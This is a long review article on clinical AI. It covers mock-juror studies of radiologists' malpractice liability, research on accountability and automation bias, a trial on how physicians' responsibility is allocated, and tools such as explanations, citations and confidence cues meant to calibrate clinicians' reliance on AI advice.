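In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage.

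In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the plaintiff after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double read. The single-read figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which used the same case. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, notes that the double-read figure is close to the earlier 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

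It isn't clear why the second read helped. Carey suggests that a single read may look like "passive deference to the machine", but the radiologist in that version had overruled the machine. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the radiologist who read twice did both. Participants apparently cared more about whether the radiologist had followed a careful process than about the two chances to see the bleed, which could be a reason for more blame.

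The difference matters to a hospital because a full second read takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to settle for itself. If what matters is recording an opinion before seeing the AI's, a quicker arrangement, such as the safety-net prompts in the German PRAIM study, might work as well. Whether reading twice also makes radiologists more accurate is a separate question. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) says that nobody knows whether a double read would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

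### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) compared how people judge doctors who follow an AI's advice and doctors who reject it. The study surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

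Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| Treatment the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
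|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. Participants therefore rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice as more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against its advice. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unorthodox AI advice, because courts favour standard care. Tobia and colleagues conclude that accepting advice to give standard care reduces a doctor's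 liability, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care does not.

The pattern was the same among US adults in 2023, but the benefit of following the AI was 0.42 points, about a third of its size in the earlier survey. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the benefit would grow as AI became more common. The results don't support that prediction, but they also can't show that attitudes changed, because the two surveys worded the question differently.

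Overall, German physicians were more lenient than the public. Their lowest rating went to the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice, so medical training doesn't seem to remove the preference for doctors who follow AI. But the sample included only 248 physicians, all from four university hospitals, and the difference between their ratings of the two doctors who gave the standard dose could be chance. Among German adults, following the AI clearly helped the doctor only when the AI recommended the standard dose.

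### Blaming the hospital

Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues published *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. In the first of its two studies, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, people held the hospital more responsible for an injury, and said they were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

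The second study compared three ways of dividing the work:

- the AI does the main task and a doctor has a limited oversight role
- the AI produces an output and a doctor reviews it or builds on it
- a doctor makes an independent assessment and works the AI's input into it

Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and said they were less likely to complain, when the doctor made an independent assessment than when the doctor started from the AI's output. Most assistive AI is closer to the latter. The result agrees with the double-read experiment, in which people were also more forgiving when the doctor had formed their own opinion. But these participants were only predicting what they would do, and saying one would sue is much easier than finding a lawyer and suing.

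AI involvement increased blame for the hospital, but in Bernstein and colleagues' first experiment it did not increase blame for a radiologist when the AI made the same mistake. This may be because people hold the hospital responsible for choosing the software. Bernstein and colleagues' participants had no way to express that view, since they could only say whether the radiologist had met a duty of care.

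When surveys offer more choices, patients hold several parties responsible. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of patients said the hospital should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% said the radiologist and 55% said the developer. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 respondents agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results if it used AI without human supervision. Many patients would apparently accept shared blame, whereas malpractice claims are usually made against the clinician.

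### Would a real jury decide the same way?

The mock jurors read a short text online and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, and the effect of that testimony is hard to predict. The radiologist's expert could explain that most marks on apparently clear scans are false, which might remove the AI penalty. The patient's expert could show the jury the scan with the AI's mark over the bleeding.

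Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the penalty larger. Suppose a court picked 12 people at random from the participants in the bleed case. At least seven of them would start on the plaintiff's side about 56% of the time with no AI, and about 92% of the time when the AI had found the bleed. If juries usually sided with their initial majority, a 17-point difference between individuals would become a difference of about 36 points between juries. Deliberation might instead lead jurors to question how much the AI's mark proved, but none of these experiments tested that.

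The radiology experiments also covered only missed findings. No participant judged a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and reported a bleed, leaving a stroke patient without a drug that would have helped. The experiments therefore show how jurors might treat a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI's mark, but not one who wrongly accepts it. The chemotherapy experiments covered both accepting and rejecting advice, but they concerned a single drug decision, and participants rated how reasonable the decision was instead of giving a verdict.

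### Why doctors may defer to AI they don't trust

If these results carry over to real cases, a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI will often face more blame than one who wrongly agrees with it. A radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit would then have a reason to act on the AI's marks, even without believing them.

Suppose a radiologist has examined a marked scan and thinks it is clear. Let *p* be the chance of a bleed in the radiologist's own opinion, *v* the chance that a jury would find against the radiologist for missing it, *L* the personal cost of losing the case, and *c* the trouble of recommending another scan. If every missed bleed led to a trial, a radiologist who cared only about these costs would call the scan clear when

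*p* · *v* · *L* < *c*

or, rearranged, when *p* is less than *c* / (*v* · *L*).

Suppose losing is 1,000 times as bad for the radiologist as the trouble of recommending another scan. In the bleed experiment, *v* was 0.563 without AI, so the radiologist would call the scan clear if the chance of a bleed were below 1 in 563. With an AI mark on record, *v* was 0.729, so the chance would have to be below 1 in 729. A radiologist who put the chance at 1 in 650 would therefore call the scan clear without AI but recommend another if the AI had marked it.

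The radiologist's trust in the AI would affect only *p*. A radiologist who thought the mark was worthless would leave *p* at 1 in 650 but still recommend the scan, because the mark had raised *v*. An observer would take this for over-reliance caused by too much trust, but training the radiologist to be more sceptical would not change the decision. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags are false alarms might change it. With *v* at 48.8%, as in the group told this, the cut-off would be 1 in 488, and the radiologist would call the scan clear.

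The shift in this example is modest and would affect only patients whose risk lies between the two cut-offs. It would be larger if a recorded mark also made patients more likely to sue, but the experiments did not measure that. Radiologists have some reason to think about lawsuits. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that the average radiologist can expect at least one malpractice claim every 100,000 studies, or about every seven years.

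Tests that a doctor orders mainly to avoid blame are a form of defensive medicine. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that these tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and make healthcare more expensive for everyone. If radiologists at the Danish hospital had ordered another scan for every false alarm, they would have rescanned 203 of 844 patients, about one in four.

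A second scan may settle whether a patient has a bleed, but a psychiatrist has no such test when software flags a patient as a suicide risk and the patient seems safe in conversation. The cautious response might be to keep the patient in hospital. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position when their assessment differed from the AI's. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

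Patients may add to the pressure on clinicians even before anything has gone wrong. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist advised waiting six months for another scan and no AI was involved, 37% preferred an immediate further test. The share was 52% when an AI recommended the immediate test and the radiologist still advised waiting. Participants also rated the radiologist lower in that case, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5, although they could not know whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

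Participants did not rate a radiologist lower for recommending more testing than the AI did. In imaging, then, the risk of blame pushes radiologists towards more testing, and towards agreeing with the AI only when it is more cautious than they are. A radiologist who suspects a bleed on a scan the AI left unmarked runs little risk by reporting it. Choosing a drug dose is different because there may be no cautious option. The chemotherapy experiments suggest that the doctor is then safer following the AI if it recommends the standard dose. If it recommends a nonstandard dose, they suggest the doctor gains little or nothing by either following or rejecting the advice.

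*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that the pressure to defer to AI could grow if it becomes part of the standard of care, because doctors could then be liable for ignoring it. Fear of lawsuits already affects some doctors' decisions. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye that did not concern AI, 77% said they had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of possible litigation. Among those with a colleague who had been sued, 83% said so, compared with 54% of the rest. A single well-known case over an ignored AI warning might therefore influence many doctors.

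There is little direct evidence that radiologists defer to AI for this reason. In an earlier experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong. On some occasions they told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept in the patient's file, and on another that the results would be deleted.

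On eight X-rays of healthy patients that the AI wrongly called abnormal, radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought it would be kept. The difference between the last two rates was statistically significant, but with only five radiologists in the analysis, it amounts to about two readings out of 40. Most of the increase occurred even when the radiologists thought the result would be deleted, which suggests that the AI had mainly persuaded them. The radiologists knew that they were in a study and that nobody could sue them, so the experiment may understate how much a permanent record affects doctors at work.

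## Does making clinicians responsible improve their use of AI?

Rules that leave the final decision to a clinician determine who must explain it to the patient. They also rest on the prediction that people check a decision more carefully when they must answer for it. In the UK interviews and focus groups reported in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most participants agreed that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for what happens to patients. But one doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked about cases where the AI's advice is wrong, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

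Making clinicians responsible could improve or worsen their use of AI. A radiologist who must explain a report may examine the scan more carefully, but may also find it safer to agree with the AI, because mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who misses something the AI had marked.

### Experiments with students and pilots

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews experiments from the 1980s that compared people who expected to justify their judgements with people who did not. The first group gave less weight to the first information they received and thought about questions in more complex ways.

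In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability also reduces automation bias. They held some students accountable for either their overall performance on a simulated flying task or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission errors and fewer commission errors than students who were not held accountable.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result from a simulated military task, in which 52 students identified targets with an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

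The experimenter's presence may explain part of these effects. Wilkins notes that the researcher in the earlier studies acted as an authority figure, whereas a radiologist on a night shift usually has nobody watching. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the rest believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups' scores differed significantly, but Wilkins did not consider the result conclusive. Most of the experiments were also short, so nobody knows whether such effects would last through a doctor's career.

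Professional pilots responded differently from the students. When Skitka's group had pilots fly a simulator with automated aids, making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported the same link in two groups of participants, though the two studies may share some data.

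The link between feeling accountable and checking more doesn't show that the feeling made the pilots careful. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and pilots who had just checked everything may have called themselves accountable for that reason.

The students and pilots may have differed because the students had little at stake until an experimenter gave them a reason to care. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so having to answer to a researcher may have added nothing. If so, clinicians probably resemble the pilots. But the simulator study may also have been unable to detect a modest effect.

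### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when others share it, which may lead people to make less effort. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen when they worked in groups of three as when they worked alone. A clinician who thinks of software as a colleague might also make less effort.

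In the experiment with 80 students described earlier, Skitka asked those who had the automated aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task. Students who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (roughly 0.6). These correlations are strong for a questionnaire, but they come from only 39 students, who answered after the task.

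In a further experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. The experiment is a poor model of two radiologists who each read a scan, because the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. It is closer to a busy senior doctor nominally supervising a junior one.

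However, people do not always shift responsibility to a machine. In four experiments, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*) had about 1,800 participants read about a harmful lending mistake made by a two-member team at a bank. Participants who imagined being on the team rated their own responsibility 7 to 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. People saw the AI as having less freedom to choose, which left the human as the one who could have acted differently.

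That finding is some evidence that clinicians won't simply blame the software. But the participants were judging a mistake that had already happened. A doctor who feels entirely responsible after a mistake may still have checked too little beforehand.

### A trial with physicians

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling physicians who is responsible changes their diagnoses. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed 10 written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the national medical licensing examination.

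For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, physicians could revise their own diagnosis and give a new confidence rating; otherwise they went straight to the next case. Three groups received a message about responsibility.

| Group | Message to the physicians | Final accuracy | Calibration gap (lower is better) |
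|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The physician alone is responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI are equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | When they disagree with the AI, physicians should verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

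Full responsibility is the condition closest to current rules. Physicians in that group were 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9 points lower to 9.8 points higher, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit or a real harm. The control group may also have assumed that they were responsible, as doctors normally are, in which case the other group learned nothing new from the message.

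Physicians who believed they shared responsibility with the AI were 9.6 points less accurate than the control group. If the message had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time (P = 0.07), which is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard. The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group, or slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis in 10 cases. The confidence interval ran from 4.3 to 20.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

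The calibration gap is the difference between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. Liu and Wu converted the seven-point confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a physician who rated every diagnosis 5 out of 7 would have a confidence of 0.67. If seven of the 10 diagnoses were right, accuracy would be 0.70 and the gap would be 0.03, close to the ideal of 0.

But that physician would have been no more confident in the seven right answers than in the three wrong ones. Measured separately for each case, the average gap would be 0.43. The dynamic group's 0.04 makes sense only as a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy. If it were an average of the gaps in each case, the physicians would have had to be almost certain of every right answer and have almost no confidence in any wrong one. The result suggests their confidence was about right on average, which is less useful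 than knowing which diagnoses to doubt. The equal-responsibility group was probably badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.88 when only half its diagnoses were right.

Liu and Wu suggest that diffusion of responsibility may explain the equal group's poor results, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The explanation is also less convincing because physicians in both the equal and dynamic groups gave themselves less credit for the diagnoses and found the work less demanding than the other physicians did. If sharing the work with the AI made physicians careless, the dynamic group should have had poor results too.

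### Was it the responsibility or the reminder?

According to the registry protocol for *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, physicians in the dynamic group saw a message about responsibility, the AI's confidence, and a prompt to verify the information. Seeing the AI's confidence or being told to verify the information could have improved their decisions even without the message about responsibility. To isolate the effect of responsibility, researchers would need another group that saw the AI's confidence and the prompt to verify, but nothing about who was responsible.

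A reminder alone does not always work. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated aid, but this did not reduce their errors. The physicians' prompt appeared only when there was a disagreement, which may have made it harder to ignore. Liu and Wu acknowledge that people might still learn to ignore it over time, and 10 cases are too few to show whether they would.

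The prompt also could not help when the physician and the AI made the same mistake, because it appeared only when they disagreed. It would be even less useful in a department where software shows its answer first, since a radiologist who has already followed the software's mark may have no separate opinion to compare with it.

It is also unclear whether the prompt reduced over-reliance or under-reliance. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so readers cannot calculate either rate. Modern chatbots usually do well on licensing examinations, so the prompt may mainly have persuaded physicians to accept good advice. This would fit with the dynamic group revising its diagnoses more often than the control group. But the equal group revised about as often as the dynamic group and finished 22 points lower. If these two groups began with similar accuracy, as Liu and Wu report, the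 equal group must have made far worse revisions, which is hard to explain if the AI was nearly always right.

With 24 physicians per group, a few unusual people could account for some of this puzzle. The physicians also knew what their group's message said, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Liu and Wu describe using simple randomisation, which would put exactly 24 people in each of the four groups only about once in 1,000 attempts. The survey platform may have filled quotas or replaced people who failed the attention checks, but Liu and Wu do not explain the equal group sizes.

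Registration is a smaller concern. Researchers register a trial in advance so that they cannot change what they measure after seeing the results. Liu and Wu say they recorded their plan on another website before collecting data, but they entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low. However, the registry protocol gives the study's start as November 2025, while the paper gives December, and the protocol states only that the plan preceded the formal analysis.

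The trial is a good reason to test prompts at moments of disagreement in real clinics. It is weak evidence against sharing liability with developers or hospitals, because participants in the equal-responsibility group were told they shared responsibility with the AI itself. Even if a developer might pay half the damages, the doctor would still be liable for the other half.

### When the consequences are real

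An on-screen message puts less pressure on clinicians than the threat of a lawsuit. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with 10 physicians, all of whom worried that doctors might rely on AI without thinking critically about the diagnosis. Because this could count as negligence, fear of liability gave the physicians a reason to check the AI's output.

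Responsibility also gave clinicians reasons to protect themselves. One said that following the institution's guidelines "protects you from liability", and two mentioned consulting other specialists before prescribing a drug. Another worried about the legal effect of documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. In a small X-ray experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, radiologists deferred slightly more to wrong AI results that would stay on file, which suggests that such records can affect clinicians' decisions.

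Increasing liability may not steadily improve decisions. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a physician and the company that makes the AI. At an intermediate level of liability, the physician may use the AI too little because fear of liability outweighs the benefits of using it. At a high level, the company has more reason to invest in accuracy, and the physician may then use the AI too much. The model includes no data on real physicians, but it shows why a policy that improves the software could also lead doctors to rely on it too much.

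### Answering for the result or for the process

People can be held accountable for the result of a decision (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). A radiologist who misses a bleed after a careful search fails the outcome standard but meets the process standard. One who clears a healthy patient without opening the images meets only the outcome standard.

Psychologists long favoured holding people accountable for how they make decisions (process accountability) rather than for the results (outcome accountability), partly because pressure to get results can make people anxious and lead them to think less carefully. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two over ten months with more than 1,000 people forecasting world events. Each forecaster could answer up to 137 questions, such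 as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

The researchers judged some forecasters on how well they followed guidelines for good forecasting (process accountability), some on their accuracy (outcome accountability) and some on both. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and its advantage grew over time. The process group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. The group judged on both was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

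In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between outcome accountability (being judged on results) and process accountability (being judged on how the work was done). Outcome accountability worked better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability worked better on simple ones, by about one standard deviation. These averages deserve little weight because the results varied greatly even among tasks of similar complexity, and all the experiments took place in laboratories. The paper also lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments and nobody in the process group of another, which suggests errors in the data.

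Together, the findings slightly favour outcome accountability for difficult judgements. The automation experiment in which accountability helped students is consistent with this, since they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But no experiment here compared the two kinds of accountability among clinicians using AI, and learning from outcomes is harder for clinicians than for forecasters because a missed cancer may take two years to become apparent.

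Outcomes are also a poor measure of one clinician's skill when serious errors are rare. The radiologists in the German hospital missed only about five known bleeds per 1,000 scans. A radiologist of average skill who read 1,000 similar scans could easily miss two or eight by chance. A hospital that punished or praised radiologists for such a difference might be responding only to luck.

Process accountability avoids that problem, but it depends on knowing how the clinician decided. The pilots in the simulator study often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an honest explanation given months later may be wrong. A record made at the time, such as the radiologist's opinion before seeing the AI's mark, would be more reliable. But if doctors must write down a reason only when they reject the AI's advice, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

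In malpractice cases, courts judge the clinician's process, but only after a patient has been harmed. A radiologist who accepts 500 correct AI reports without opening the images will never have to explain any of them in court. A hospital could detect this by reviewing a random sample of reports, including correct ones.

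## What helps clinicians match their trust to the AI's reliability?

Accountability gives clinicians a reason to check AI advice but doesn't help them identify which advice needs checking. Training helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had completed 20 hours of training still followed planted errors. Other measures change what the software shows, when it shows it, or which cases clinicians review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 that reported trust in line with the AI's competence. Good explanations, signals of the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance all seemed to matter, though three of the 11 studies also reported over-reliance or similar biases.

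### Explanations of what the AI saw

An explanation should help a clinician notice when the AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. In a hypothetical example from Ferrario and Loi, a dermatologist overrules an AI after learning that it was influenced mostly by skin well away from the lesion. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the output.

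Explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased AI model in a 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues. The 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps explained its output. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered only about two points of the loss, which could be chance. Even if they recovered 7.2 points, the upper end of the confidence interval, more than a third of the loss would remain.

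According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians saw heat maps showing that the biased models used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heat map shows only where the AI found something, so the clinician has to work out what it found and whether it matters.

Other experiments with heat maps have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, though the further gain could be due to chance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding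 lung lesions with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The article also argues that human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those explanations anyway.

Explanations may help some clinicians even if they have no clear effect on average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age with an AI's predictions, then with explanations as well. The explanations did not significantly change average reliance or trust. However, clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, which is consistent with using them to judge each case.

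### Explanations in words

Unlike a heat map, an LLM can give reasons for its diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

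Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to catch GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. (The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right as well as the diagnosis.)

| Format of GPT-4's advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
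| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 made radiologists more willing to follow right advice than a bare diagnosis did, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The radiologists who saw the reasoning also had slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers considered only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worst, perhaps because it looked complete. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the bare diagnoses 63, so the reasoning probably added about half a minute of reading per case.

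Fluent explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to predict whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course. Written explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve their accuracy. The most persuasive explanations may have slowed them down.

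LLM explanations did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw an explanation agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. Explanations may have worked better here because everything needed to check a logical argument is on the page, whereas nobody can check why a particular student is likely to fail. If so, an explanation is most useful when it refers to something the clinician can inspect, such as a visible feature of a scan.

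### Citations

Citations let clinicians inspect the sources given for an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians written questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the LLM's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what physicians did when their first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, or the reverse.

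| Physician's rating of the citations | LLM right, physician wrong at first: switched to the LLM's answer | LLM wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the LLM | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the LLM | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had reason to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported. In these disagreements, the LLM was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support its answer and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But in the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer 15 times. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and noticing this takes longer than seeing that the passage is relevant.

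The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the ratings may not have caused the switches. Physicians already inclined to accept the LLM's answer may have been more likely to rate its citations as supportive. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

### Warnings about individual cases

Software can also mark the advice that most needs checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* by randomly assigning 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light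 based on the average of three LLMs' ratings.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. The trial can't separate the effects of the stated accuracy and the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both. The effects probably differ, since ChatGPT's average accuracy is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of everything it recommends, while physicians can use the traffic light to decide where to spend their time.

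Under the plan in the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light's color would depend on the average of confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Both groups would work in sessions of about 75 minutes, so the cues apparently helped without a longer session.

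One of the three raters was thus the model that gave the advice. This mattered little in the trial because the researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to approve them. In a clinic, ChatGPT would make the errors itself, and a model may well approve a mistake it has just made.

When one AI model gives a wrong answer, models from other companies may approve it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a better model will not necessarily be a more independent checker. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude family,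 all missed the same six of 46 difficult science questions, though flawed questions may explain some of these misses.

Agreement between models on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same clinical answer 81% of the time, but on average both models cited only about 9% of the medical concepts that either one cited. A reassuring signal based on such agreement would overstate the support for the answer.

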